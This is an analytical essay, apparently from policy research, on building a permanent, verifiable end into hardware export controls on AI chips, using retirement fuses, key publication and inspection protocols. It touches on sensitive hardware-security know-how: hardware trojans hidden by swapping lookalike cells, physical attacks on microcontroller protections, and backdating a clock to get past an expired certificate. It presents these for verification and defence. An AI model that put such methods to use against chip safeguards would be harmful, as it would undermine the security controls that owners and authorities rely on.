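A certificate is a signed file used to confirm that a cryptographic key is genuine, usually until a set date. On 9 March 2025 at 16:44 UTC, a certificate that authenticated Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio expired after ten years, according to Thomson (2025). The devices, which play video or music from a phone on a television or speakers, showed an "untrusted device" error and stopped working. This was a case of lock-down at expiry, though nothing suggests that Google intended it.

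Notices from Google (2025) show how long recovery took. Google began sending out a fix on 13 March and declared the disruption over on 17 March. But many owners had followed Google's own troubleshooting guide and factory-reset their devices. They couldn't set them up again without a new version of the phone app, which reached everyone on 20 March, eleven days after the expiry. Some got round this by setting the phone's date to before 9 March, according to a post on Google Nest Community (2025). The earlier date made the expired certificate appear valid.

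The devices could recover because they could still download and install firmware after the certificate expired, as long as they were online. If Google had abandoned the product and destroyed its signing keys, they might have stayed broken.

Windows PCs had the opposite experience in 2026. Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a PC, relied on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. In February, Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) told owners that a PC without the 2023 replacements would still start and install ordinary updates, but would get no new protection for the start-up process. Two of the old certificates expired in June. The last major one expired on 19 October, as Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) reported. Five days later, Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows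 caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) reported, in line with Microsoft's forecast, that PCs without the replacements were still starting but no longer getting start-up patches.

Many PCs needed that tolerance. Microsoft released an update on 24 June to spread the new certificates, but many computers still lacked them afterwards, according to Digital Citizen's *Windows Secure Boot certificate updates are still rolling out*. Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* reported that Microsoft had also arranged for the replacement process to keep working after the old certificates expired.

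On some PCs, replacing the certificates was more dangerous than letting them expire. In July, Microsoft paused the update for certain models because faulty firmware could keep them from starting once they had the new certificates (WinFuture, *Windows 11*, 2026). Some older machines may never get the certificates because their manufacturers no longer supply updates (Collins, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, 2026).

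The next deadline could be worse, because it affects the system that delivers repairs. Microsoft will replace the certificates behind Windows Update during 2027. Pogorelec (2026) warns in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that PCs without the preparatory updates could then stop receiving security fixes.

Neither expiry freed owners from any restriction. The Chromecasts stopped working, and the PCs kept enforcing the old start-up check with expired certificates. Likewise, if a vendor signed a chip control's code with a certificate that expires in 2032, the chips might keep enforcing the control for years afterwards.

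### Preparing for the date

Vendors should test that the controls expire correctly before they sell the chips. A vendor could make a few hundred chips with a final date one month away and let buyers observe the result. This is better than moving the clock forward on ordinary chips, because owners could use the same feature to release theirs early. The trial should include chips with dead batteries, chips without a network and chips that have missed several updates. It should also cover the expiry of every other certificate involved, including those for the time servers and the update channel. A chip due to release itself in 2032 could fail to do so if the certificate it needs to check the date expires in 2030.

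The sales contract should state what the chip does on the final date and what it does when it can't establish the date. If the restrictions lift when the date is unknown, owners gain by disabling the clock, and if they stay in place, the authority gains by withholding the time. For a control meant to lift at expiry, a fair compromise is to keep the chip running under its existing rules until the owner supplies signed proof that the date has passed. The owner has a strong incentive to get that proof, and the authority can't easily suppress it if rival parties run the servers that issue it.

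A control is easiest to extend quietly when the vendor is repairing failed chips. Google repaired the Chromecasts with new firmware, and owners were glad to get it. If a clock fault stopped thousands of AI chips, their owners would probably also install whatever firmware the vendor sent, even if it moved the control's final date from 2032 to 2035.

The repair tools should therefore be in the chip from the start, with narrow powers. A single approver could issue an emergency licence that keeps the chip running for 30 days under the existing rules. Correcting the clock would need signatures from both sides, and the chip would log each correction where its owner could read it. Neither tool could change the final date, and firmware repairs would have to preserve it too. Once the chip has accepted proof that the date has passed, it should record this permanently in an eFuse, so that a later clock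 fault can't bring the restrictions back.

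## Building a permanent end into the chip with one-way fuses

An eFuse that records the final date protects owners from a faulty clock, but not from new firmware. If the firmware checks the fuse to determine whether the control still applies, the next signed update can remove that check. To end the control permanently, the fuse would have to disable it in the chip's wiring, where no update could restore it.

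Nobody seems to have published a design for an AI chip control that includes a permanent end. Published designs mostly use fuses to destroy the chip after a break-in, and Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding thousands or millions of fuses for this purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests deleting a key that the chip needs to start. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, required that nobody could bypass the check "without rendering the computing device permanently inoperable".

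A retirement fuse is a deliberate bypass that leaves the chip working, so it conflicts with that requirement. No one has built a prototype either, and designers would have to assemble the fuse from parts made for other purposes.

### Why a fuse goes only one way

An eFuse starts as a thin conducting strip. *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides* (Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer, 2002) describes one about 1.2 micrometres long, made of silicon with a cobalt compound on top. A 200-microsecond pulse of current heated the strip to an estimated 850°C and swept the cobalt towards one end. The resistance rose from about 120 ohms to a few million. Reading the fuse afterwards can't undo the change, because so little current gets through.

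Whether a fuse stays blown depends partly on how well the chip writes it. Older nickel-chromium fuses tended to grow back, and Kothandaraman and colleagues report that strips opened by other means, such as melting, were unstable after repeated heating and cooling.

An antifuse works the other way round. It starts as an insulator, and a high voltage breaks through a thin oxide layer, leaving a permanent conducting path. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs, explains that an electron microscope can show which eFuses are blown, whereas antifuses are harder to find. That makes antifuses better for storing secret keys. A retirement fuse holds no secret, so it helps if the fuse is easy to see and therefore easier to check.

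Current AI chips can't use the 2002 design unchanged. According to a TechInsights article on Design & Reuse, newer manufacturing processes no longer include the silicon layer its fuses were made from, so chipmakers switched to metal fuses. The old measurements therefore illustrate the principle but are little help in estimating how often a fuse in a current chip would fail.

### Fuses in phones and data-centre chips

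Many devices already contain one-way fuses. IEEE's *eFuse*, an introductory guide, lists uses such as replacing faulty memory cells and storing serial numbers and start-up keys. A chip can write these fuses after leaving the factory, as it would have to do with a retirement fuse.

Samsung phones have a "warranty bit", which the phone writes when someone loads unapproved system software. The phone still works, but it permanently loses some security features, including Samsung's payment service. A retirement fuse would do something fairly similar, permanently ending one function while the rest of the device keeps working.

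Nvidia's H100 AI chip can block old firmware, according to the product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). That feature can't permanently end a control, because Nvidia could still sign newer firmware that restores it.

The nearest precedent in data-centre hardware is the lifecycle state. Caliptra, an open-source security component that Nvidia and other companies helped to design, has three states: unprovisioned, manufacturing and production. They are stored in two bits as 00, 01 and 11, and each step permanently sets one more bit, so the chip can't go back. OpenTitan, another open-source design, has a longer sequence that ends in repair or scrap. Moving a finished chip into the repair state requires a secret token, and the chip wipes its owner's stored data first.

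Ansari reports that the flexHEG designers recommend a design like OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor. Designers could therefore add a "retired" state to an existing sequence of states. The hard part is connecting that state to everything that restricts the AI chip.

### What the fuse has to cut

In the strongest flexHEG design, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor monitors. Cutting power to the interlock would stop the chip altogether, so the fuse would have to open a direct path around the interlock and disable the guarantee processor's ability to block anything. A few logic gates are enough to ensure that the chip blocks an operation only if the guarantee processor orders the block and the fuse is unwritten, but those gates have to be fixed wiring.

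If the interlock also encrypts traffic between chips, a chip that bypasses it can no longer communicate with neighbours that are still under control, so an owner would have to bypass the interlock on every chip in a cluster at once.

The retirement fuse also has to disarm the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If the fuse retired only the processor, the enclosure might still destroy the chip when a technician opened it for repairs. The fuse must disarm the enclosure only after the bypass is complete and the chip has wiped its secrets. Otherwise a thief could disarm the enclosure and then extract the keys.

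Some controls could be disabled by a fuse at any of several points. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing a chip by limiting its access to its own memory. In simulations of an older Nvidia chip, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The throttling is mainly meant to restrain AI systems that misbehave, but an outside authority could also send the signal to slow the chip.

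Ma and Forzani's four throttles are similar to existing chip circuits, such as those that divide up the cache, a store of frequently used data. If a chip needs the same circuits for ordinary work, a fuse can't remove them and would have to hold each limit permanently at its maximum. If the fuse cut only the authority's signal, another trigger, such as the on-chip detector they also discuss, could still activate the throttles.

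Fuses are good at ending a power to block the chip, but they do much less to end a duty to report, such as a location check. A location check needs only a key, a network connection and firmware that replies to a landmark. Designers could give the chip a separate location key and have the fuse disconnect it, but a vendor could write new firmware that replies with the confidential computing key instead.

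The fuse also has to override every other setting. The RP2350, a cheap microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, keeps its security settings in antifuses, and for some of them the documentation from Embassy, an open-source software project, gives this rule: "Disables always supersede enables." A retirement fuse needs the same priority over any firmware, no matter how many approvers have signed it. It should also be impossible for anyone to write extra fuses that change "retired" into an error code that locks the chip.

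Even a correctly written fuse depends on the circuits that read it. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that four entrants in a prize contest defeated the RP2350's protections, all with physical access to the chip. Designers should therefore test the whole path from the fuse to the circuit it controls.

### Who can write it

An owner who could write the fuse at any time could end the control at will. But if only the government could write it, the owner would again have to rely on a promise that the control will end. A better design allows the fuse to be written in two ways. Before the final date, three of five approvers could sign a retirement order. After that date, the chip would need only proof of the time, signed by enough of the servers run by rivals, and no approver could prevent the write.

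The chip should write the fuse automatically on the final date, without giving its owner a choice. Some owners might want to keep the control to reassure customers, but a government or vendor could pressure owners who had a choice into keeping it, for example by refusing to repair chips whose control had ended.

An irreversible release would be an extremely attractive target for attackers, because one forged order might permanently lift the restrictions on every chip. Much of that risk exists already. Anyone who stole enough approvers' keys could sign a flexHEG update with no restrictions in it. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the licence keys for his embedded off-switch could bypass it completely, and nobody could replace the matching keys because they are part of the circuit. Retirement keys could be safer than either, since the approvers would use them only once and could keep them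 offline until then.

A waiting period would help with the remaining risk. After a valid early order, the chip would suspend its restrictions but wait 30 days before writing the fuse. During those 30 days, four of the five approvers could cancel the order if they discovered a theft. Cancelling should take more signatures than retiring the restrictions. Otherwise, one reluctant government could keep undoing the decision. The final-date route should have no waiting period, because nobody needs to approve it.

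Writing a fuse takes electrical power. Petrie notes that antifuses need a high-voltage source, which someone may be able to disable. He is concerned about the chip's owner, who could reuse a licence if the chip failed to record it. When the fuse is meant to retire the controls, the owner wants the write to succeed and the authority may not. Updatable firmware should therefore be unable to keep the voltage off.

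### Ten thousand locks on one chip

The embedded off-switch is the hardest published design to retire, because one chip could contain 10,000 of its licence-checking circuits, or blocks. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest of the chip. But retiring the off-switch means ending the licence check in every block, because a single block that still requires a licence can make the chip's results wrong.

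One central fuse with a wire to all the blocks would be cheap, but it would recreate the weakness the design was meant to avoid, because an attacker could concentrate on that wire. Giving each block its own fuse would be safer. Each block already contains a circuit for checking signatures, which it could also use to check the retirement order.

With so many fuses, even a low failure rate would affect many chips. Suppose that one write in 10,000 fails and that failures are independent. The chance that all 10,000 single fuses work is then 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so about 63 per cent of chips would still have at least one live block.

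Extra fuses would solve most of this problem. The RP2350 already stores some of its lock settings in triplicate and takes a majority vote, according to Embassy. If each block had three fuses and retired when two were written, it would fail to retire only if at least two writes failed. The probability of that is about 3 in 100 million. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, about 300 chips per million would still have a live block.

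Voting also affects how often a block retires too early. The last column below assumes that one unwritten fuse in 10,000 wrongly reads as written.

| Fuses in each block | Block retires when | Chips with a live block after retirement | Blocks per chip that retire early by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | It reads as written | 63% | 1 |
| Three | Two read as written | About 300 per million | 0.0003 |
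| Three | Any one reads as written | About 1 in 100 million | 3 |

The last of the three rules is the best for this off-switch, because losing three blocks out of 10,000 hardly weakens the control, while one block that stays live can ruin a retired chip. A flexHEG with a single bypass needs the two-of-three rule, because otherwise one false reading could release the whole chip.

These figures leave out faults that affect many fuses at once. If the blocks share one voltage source and it fails in one chip in 1,000, then 1,000 chips per million stay locked, even with voting among the fuses. Two independent sources with the same failure rate would reduce that to about one per million.

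Chip area and writing time are smaller problems. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) describes fuse cells that each occupy 6.2 square micrometres and take 20 microseconds to write. At that size, 30,000 of them would cover less than a fifth of a square millimetre, though scattering them across a chip would need more wiring. The chip could write them one at a time in about 0.6 seconds. Writing 30,000 of the 2002 fuses all at once, at 10 milliamps each, would draw 300 amps.

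If the power fails while the chip is retiring blocks, some will have retired and others won't, so the chip should be able to use the same retirement order again after a restart. Ordinary licences in this design work only once because each is tied to a new random number from the block. A retirement order doesn't need that protection, since retiring a block twice changes nothing.

Testing is harder, because a manufacturer can't normally prove that a one-time fuse will work without using it up, as *I-fuse* (Chung, 2021) points out. Chung, who chairs a company that sells fuse technology, says its design avoids this problem because a low enough initial resistance shows that a fuse can be written. Without such a design, buyers would have to test sample chips and then retire them. If 3,000 randomly chosen chips all unlocked correctly, buyers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one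 in 1,000 would fail. Some of the samples should be old, because testing new chips would reveal little about how the fuses behave after five years in a hot data centre.

### What owners lose when the fuse is written

A flexHEG can also provide services that owners may want, such as proving to a customer that nobody has copied their data, or keeping a company's AI model encrypted so that only approved chips can run it. A fuse that shut down the entire guarantee processor would end these services along with the restrictions.

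The fuse should therefore disable as little as possible. It could remove the ability to block work and require licences, and leave the chip's identity key and encryption under the owner's control. The drawback is that more of the old hardware keeps working, and the vendor might use it for reporting. Owners who don't need the identity key or encryption could have a second fuse that disables the rest.

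Other companies' secrets need protection too. A developer may send an encrypted model to someone else's chip because the guarantee processor prevents copying. If retirement opened a path around that processor while the model was still in memory, the chip's owner could copy it. The chip must therefore wipe such data before it opens the bypass, as OpenTitan does with its owner's data before repair, and developers need notice so they can move their models elsewhere. Once the bypass is open, the chip must identify itself as retired so that nobody sends it another model expecting the old protection.

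Rival governments that retire their chips also can't put the same control back into them if they later want a new agreement. Aarne and Petrie see a similar drawback in rules that can only loosen, and the drawback is greater with a retirement fuse.

A government that wanted to restore a control would find it easier to require one in the next generation of chips, which the old fuses don't affect, than to reverse the fuses in existing chips, so physical reversal is probably not the main danger. Refilling the gap in a blown fuse is impractical, though a well-equipped laboratory can sometimes alter the circuits around it. Petrie points out that features on advanced AI chips are smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve. Anyone restoring a control this way would also need to get each chip from its owner, and a government able to do that could keep the chips.

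### Licences and keys instead of fuses

An authority could try to end a control without new hardware, by issuing a licence that never expires or by publishing or deleting the key that signs licences. The results differ sharply between designs.

| Method | flexHEG that requires licences | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement fuse | Bypasses the guarantee processor for good | Must work in every block |
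| Perpetual licence | Lasts until new firmware rejects it | Impossible |
| Publishing the licence key | Lasts until new firmware replaces the key | Frees the chips for good, if owners get the secrets for every type of block |
| Deleting the licence key | Chips stop or fall back to the baseline ruleset | Chips stop for good |

A perpetual licence is the easiest to issue and the easiest to revoke, but it doesn't fit Petrie's firmware-based scheme, in which a restart cancels even the longest licence. The authority could issue a large stock of licences in advance, but a chip that recorded each used licence by blowing one of 100 spare eFuses would run out of fuses after 100 restarts. A stock of licences wouldn't work with the embedded off-switch at all, because nobody can prepare a licence that answers a random number a block hasn't generated yet.

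Publishing the key works much better for the embedded off-switch. Owners could run a small program that signed a new licence for each block after every restart. Since the matching public key is part of the circuit, no later update could make the chip reject those licences. Petrie's firmware-based scheme stores the regulator's public key in the firmware, so the vendor could replace it in the next update.

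Petrie also recommends mixing several types of block in each chip, in case one type has a flaw. Some types have no public key and share a secret with the authority. To unlock those blocks, the authority would have to publish the secret for every one of them. For a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each, at 256 bits a block, the list would be about 320 gigabytes. A list that size is easy to distribute, but the authority must have kept it, and a chip whose secrets were missing from it would stay locked.

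Publishing the key frees smuggled and stolen chips as well as lawfully held ones. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage if a key is stolen, which would also let an authority free the chips in stages. The published key must have no other use. If the approvers of a flexHEG signed both licences and firmware with one key, publishing it would let an intruder install malicious firmware on any chip they could reach.

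If an authority gave up its power by deleting the key, it would permanently disable every chip with the embedded off-switch. In a flexHEG, deleting the key is safe only once the retirement fuses have worked in every chip.

A flexHEG meant to end permanently needs a retirement fuse, because new firmware can undo the other methods. For the embedded off-switch, publishing the keys is better because it needs no extra circuits and no fuse writes that might fail, and owners can test a published key by signing a licence with it. The authority could still refuse to publish, so before the first chip goes on sale it should split the keys and any block secrets among five holders in rival countries, any three of whom can reconstruct them. No single holder could then release the chips early or keep them locked after the final date.

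## Proving to outsiders that the control is gone

A fuse can permanently end a control, but a foreign government still has to believe that it did. In 2025, Nvidia had difficulty convincing China that a control was absent, even though the company says it never existed. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. The regulator, quoted by TRT World, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and statements by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. CPO Magazine noted that no public evidence supported the accusation.

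Nvidia's public evidence was no better. A spokesperson told a Chinese newspaper that evening that the chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. In August Reber repeated the denial at greater length on the company's blog. He listed "independent validation" as one requirement of good security, but cited no audit, design file or experiment that a Chinese engineer could repeat.

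The regulator had also told Nvidia to submit "relevant proof materials", according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It is hard to think of a document that would have been enough. A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, and other disputes soon overtook this one. By mid-September, Nvidia also faced a Chinese antitrust investigation (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia now says in its filings that it is effectively shut out of China's data-centre market. But ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) cites a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion of Chinese projects tied to restricted Nvidia chips, so many Chinese buyers still want them.

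### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

Proving that a chip has no remote switch is harder than proving that it has one, because someone has to rule out every place a switch could be rather than trigger it once. A chip whose control has been retired is a harder case than the H20, because everyone agrees that the control used to be there.

Attestation is weak evidence here because it comes from the parts whose retirement is in doubt. In a flexHEG, the guarantee processor would sign the statement that it has retired. Anyone who had rigged the processor to keep working could rig the statement too. A second, hidden control wouldn't appear in the statement, which covers only the settings its designers chose to include.

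### Evidence that leaves the chip intact

A signed fuse reading is still worth collecting from every chip, because it costs almost nothing. Each request would contain a fresh random number, as in Roughtime, so that a chip couldn't reply with an old reading. The readings would reveal accidental failures, such as chips that still have the control because they were in storage when it was retired on the others. A sceptical state would doubt that the reading is true and that the fuse is connected to anything. Designers could reduce the first doubt by running a wire from the fuse to a contact on the outside of the package, where anyone could check the fuse with a meter.

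Publishing the chip's design lets engineers trace the fuse to the gates it controls. The vendor can also make its firmware reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file as the vendor and can confirm that the official file contains nothing extra. But outsiders still can't confirm that the factory built the published design, or that the design has no flaw everyone has missed. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think a backdoor would be much harder to hide if rival states designed the device together and had to justify each choice to one another.

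Aarne and Petrie suggest a way for rivals who can't work together to protect against either side's backdoors. Each could supply a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the two outputs didn't match. This would complicate retirement, because a device with only one active processor would presumably lock, so both processors would have to be retired together.

Withholding licences is a more direct test. Testers start a chip whose control has supposedly been removed, with no valid licence and no network, run heavy workloads on it for weeks, and compare its speed with that of a chip that never had the control. For a location check, they reconnect the network and look for messages to a landmark server. The test doesn't need the vendor's help, and it would expose a fuse that reads as written but doesn't disconnect the control.

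Outsiders could still doubt whether a chip contains a hidden switch that waits for one particular message. A 128-bit message has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A million chips, each trying a billion values a second for ten years, would test roughly one in 10¹⁵ of them. A hidden reporting function could also send nothing until it received a request.

### Looking inside the silicon

To find a switch that gives no outward sign, inspectors have to look for its circuit. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a digital camera with its infrared-blocking filter removed can photograph a chip through its back. Andrew Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, did this with chips already mounted on circuit boards. Owners could therefore inspect the chips they will use, whereas a chip sent to a distant laboratory might be swapped before it is returned.

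The sharpest of these images have a resolution of about one micrometre, which is enough to show blocks of memory and other large structures but not individual logic gates. A fuse as long as the one Kothandaraman and colleagues described in 2002 would be about one pixel long. Infrared is useful mainly for detecting large additions, such as a circuit that gives false answers to a self-test. Huang proposes making self-tests so hard to fake that the extra circuit would be big enough to photograph. Inspectors would also need to see the back of the chip. A flexHEG's enclosure would probably cover it, so they would have to wait until the retirement fuse had disarmed the enclosure.

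X-rays show much finer detail. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports three-dimensional images of part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. But the researchers had cut a sample less than 5 micrometres wide out of the chip, and the X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. A large AI chip covers roughly 800 square millimetres, about 40 million times the sample's area. The institute has also used the synchrotron to examine uncut chips, at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Without a synchrotron, the semiconductor industry has "no great options" for rapid non-destructive imaging finer than 500 nanometres, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026).

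A thorough inspection usually destroys the chip. Technicians remove it layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a blind test of this method in 2023. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so a colleague altered the design files in 40 places, and they looked for the mismatches. They found 37. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, and leading AI chips have much smaller features.

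They also had about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip's logic. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Inspectors would do better to concentrate on the guarantee processor, the fuse and the bypass. They couldn't do this with the embedded off-switch, because its blocks are spread across the chip.

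Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, with more worrying results. In all four generations of chip, they found cells that look the same but do different things. Many are opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it. By swapping such cells, they designed a working backdoor for a small processor that the images could not reveal. Designers can easily prevent these swaps by avoiding the lookalike cells from the start, which takes little extra space and barely slows the chip. Other tampering is harder to rule out, because a factory can change how a transistor behaves by altering the impurities in its silicon, and ordinary electron-microscope images don't show this.

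### How many chips to inspect

When an inspection destroys the chip, inspectors can check only a few, and *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that an attacker may tamper with only part of a batch. The inspectors must therefore choose the chips themselves, at random, after the vendor has committed to the whole batch. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends this "cut-and-choose" approach for any such inspection.

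If the inspectors sample a fraction *p* of all the chips, and *n* of the chips are bad, the chance that they pick at least one bad chip is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices are bad, inspectors have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of picking at least one, which leaves an attacker a 37 per cent chance of getting them all through. With only ten bad devices, the attacker would succeed 99 per cent of the time.

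A buyer may care more about the share of bad chips than about catching a particular batch. If 1 per cent of chips are bad, the chance that 299 random ones are all good is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. So if 299 chips pass, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are bad. The buyer needs to test about the same number whether the fleet has a hundred thousand chips or ten million, but a fleet of a million could pass and still contain nearly 10,000 bad chips.

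| Chips sampled from a million | Chance of picking a bad one if 10 are bad | If 100 are bad | If 1,000 are bad | If 10,000 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling the whole fleet gives little assurance to an owner who fears being singled out. Suppose a vendor left the control working in 1,000 chips and sold them all to one ministry, which owns 5,000 chips in total. A sample of 299 from the world's million chips would probably miss them, while a sample of 299 from the ministry's own racks would almost certainly include some. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning chips to customers at random, so that an attacker couldn't direct a bad batch to a chosen buyer.

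All these figures assume that inspectors can recognise a bad chip. If they miss half the bad chips they examine, the 63 per cent chance falls to 39 per cent. If every chip has the same flaw and nobody knows how to detect it, the chance of finding it is zero, whether they examine 299 chips or the full million. Random sampling shows that the other chips are probably like the ones in the laboratory. Finding a flaw that they all share takes a new kind of test or an outsider with a new idea, so Aarne and Petrie would let independent security researchers obtain randomly chosen devices and attack them.

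### Destroying keys in front of witnesses

If a control accepts only signed commands, destroying the signing key disables it in every chip, even if nobody has inspected the chip or found the switch. Destroying the key in front of witnesses is therefore the strongest evidence available, provided that the chips no longer need the key to run. Witnesses can watch a machine crush the devices that hold the key and shred the servers' disks, as a British minister did with the National Identity Register.

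Witnesses to a key's destruction can't see whether a copy exists somewhere else. A key is short enough to write on a slip of paper, and a hidden second control would have its own key. There is less doubt if witnesses from rival states also watched the authority create the key inside a device designed never to reveal it, and if they numbered every authorised backup. Where the design allows it, publishing the key instead of destroying it would make hidden copies harmless.

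### South Africa's dismantled nuclear weapons

International inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons and was working on a seventh when it stopped production in November 1989. It took the weapons apart before any inspectors arrived. By September 1991 it had melted down their uranium and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's member states asked it to check that South Africa's declaration was complete (nothing was missing from it) as well as correct (everything on it existed).

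South Africa's initial inventory didn't mention weapons, which shows how easily a declaration can omit something important. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA's September 1992 report didn't mention them either, though it noted that the uranium figures didn't balance. In March 1993 President de Klerk disclosed the programme and invited the inspectors to examine it. One inspector recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the subject itself, because South Africa had far more enriched uranium than its research reactor could account for.

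The inspectors used 15 years of operating records and hand calculators to work out how much uranium South Africa's enrichment plant could have produced. Laboratories in several countries dated samples of the paper and ink to check that the records were genuine. The government promised access "anytime, anyplace", but it limited who could see the weapons' designs, so the team leader and one colleague spent about four days in a vault, matching serial numbers on surviving parts to the logbook for each weapon. Afterwards the inspectors burned truckloads of records in the desert and filled in the shafts that South Africa had dug for a nuclear test. They returned for years to check that equipment from the programme was still in peaceful use.

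The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) defines destruction in a way that would also suit chips. One of its tests is whether anyone could restore the item "faster or more economically" than they could design or build it again. A control would fail that test if its code were still on a vendor's backup tape.

South Africa had destroyed most of the classified documents on its nuclear weapons programme before it announced the programme. It had kept no record of how it took apart its first device, built for a demonstration, or of the unenriched uranium it used in experiments. Inspectors also couldn't rule out that copies of the destroyed records survived. The IAEA therefore reported cautiously that it had found "no indication casting doubt" on South Africa's account of its weapons-grade uranium. The government gave the agency exact figures but didn't publish them, and Cirincione (2004)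 argued in *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* that questions would remain until it did. The IAEA didn't list South Africa among the countries with no sign of undeclared nuclear material until its statement for 2010, partly because that finding required a stricter inspection agreement, which South Africa adopted only in 2002.

For a chip control, counting the hardware would be the easier part. Nobody can copy a chip or a kilogram of uranium, so inspectors can compare what a factory made with what exists. Keys and code can be copied, like the weapon drawings, and no inspection can prove that every copy is gone. In South Africa, inspectors could check whether the declaration was complete only because operators had broken their own rules and kept those 15 years of records. South Africa also wanted the world to believe its declaration, and a government that ended a chip control reluctantly would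 probably give inspectors less to work with.

### A retirement protocol

A neutral inspection body could follow these steps for a control with a retirement fuse. The sample sizes assume a million chips.

1. Before the first sale, the vendor gives the inspectors the design files and the firmware's source code. Witnesses from rival states watch the authority create each key, and they number every backup.
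2. When the control is due to end, the vendor, the authority and their contractors each sign an inventory of what they hold. The vendor adds the serial number of every chip it made, and the inspectors compare the list with factory and shipping records. Nobody deletes anything yet.
3. The chips write their fuses. The inspectors collect a signed reading from each one and publish the number of chips that don't respond.
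4. The inspectors draw 3,000 serial numbers at random and collect those chips themselves. Any owner who fears being singled out can pay for a separate draw of 299 from its own racks.
5. The sampled chips run for a month with no licence and no network, and then for a month on a network that the inspectors monitor. If one stops, slows down or contacts a landmark, the process halts until the inspectors know why and have tested more chips from the same batch.
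6. Two laboratories in rival countries take apart 299 of the chips and compare the guarantee processor, fuse and bypass with the design files. The inspectors have secretly altered 40 places in the files, as in the Bochum test. If the laboratories find all 40, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about 7 per cent of changes of that kind.
7. Witnesses then watch the destruction of the control's keys and licence servers, and account for every numbered backup. If a backup is missing, the authority has to say so publicly.
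8. The inspectors publish the number of missing chips, the laboratories' error rates and every request for access that someone refused. They report that they found no indication of a working control, and don't certify that none exists. The authority then deletes its location records, and the inspectors keep the rest under seal.
9. For the next five years the inspectors can visit any site involved at short notice. Each year they test a fresh random sample and compare the vendor's new firmware with its published source code, in case an update has brought the control back.

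## Removing the vendor's reasons to keep remote control

Even after the removal of a chip control has passed inspection, the vendor might issue an update that restores it without any government asking. If a chip's functions depend on signed licences, the vendor can charge for features, cut off customers who break a contract, sell the same hardware at different prices and collect data from every machine. A vendor that relies on any of these has its own reason to keep the control after the responsible agency has lost interest.

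### IBM's locked processors

IBM has sold locked computing power since January 1999, when it announced Capacity Upgrade on Demand for its S/390 G5 mainframes. These machines left the factory with more processors than the customer had paid for. A customer could go from two active processors to three without shutting the machine down, because the third was already inside (Prickett Morgan, 1999). Going from five to ten still meant installing hardware over a weekend. A companion option let IBM switch on emergency capacity remotely, according to ESJ's *Inside IBM* (1999).

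*Capacity on Demand* (2003), an IBM sales presentation for its smaller iSeries servers, gives list prices of $20,000 to $30,000 to unlock one processor permanently and $1,100 to $1,300 to use one for a day. By November 2002 IBM had shipped more than 1,700 standby processors in these servers, and customers had permanently unlocked only about 20 per cent of them.

The lock also let IBM charge two groups of customers different prices. A 32-processor server with 24 processors active had a planned list price of at least $1.44 million. Customers who wanted a spare machine for disasters could buy a 32-processor server with four active for $900,000, but IBM gave them no way to unlock the rest permanently.

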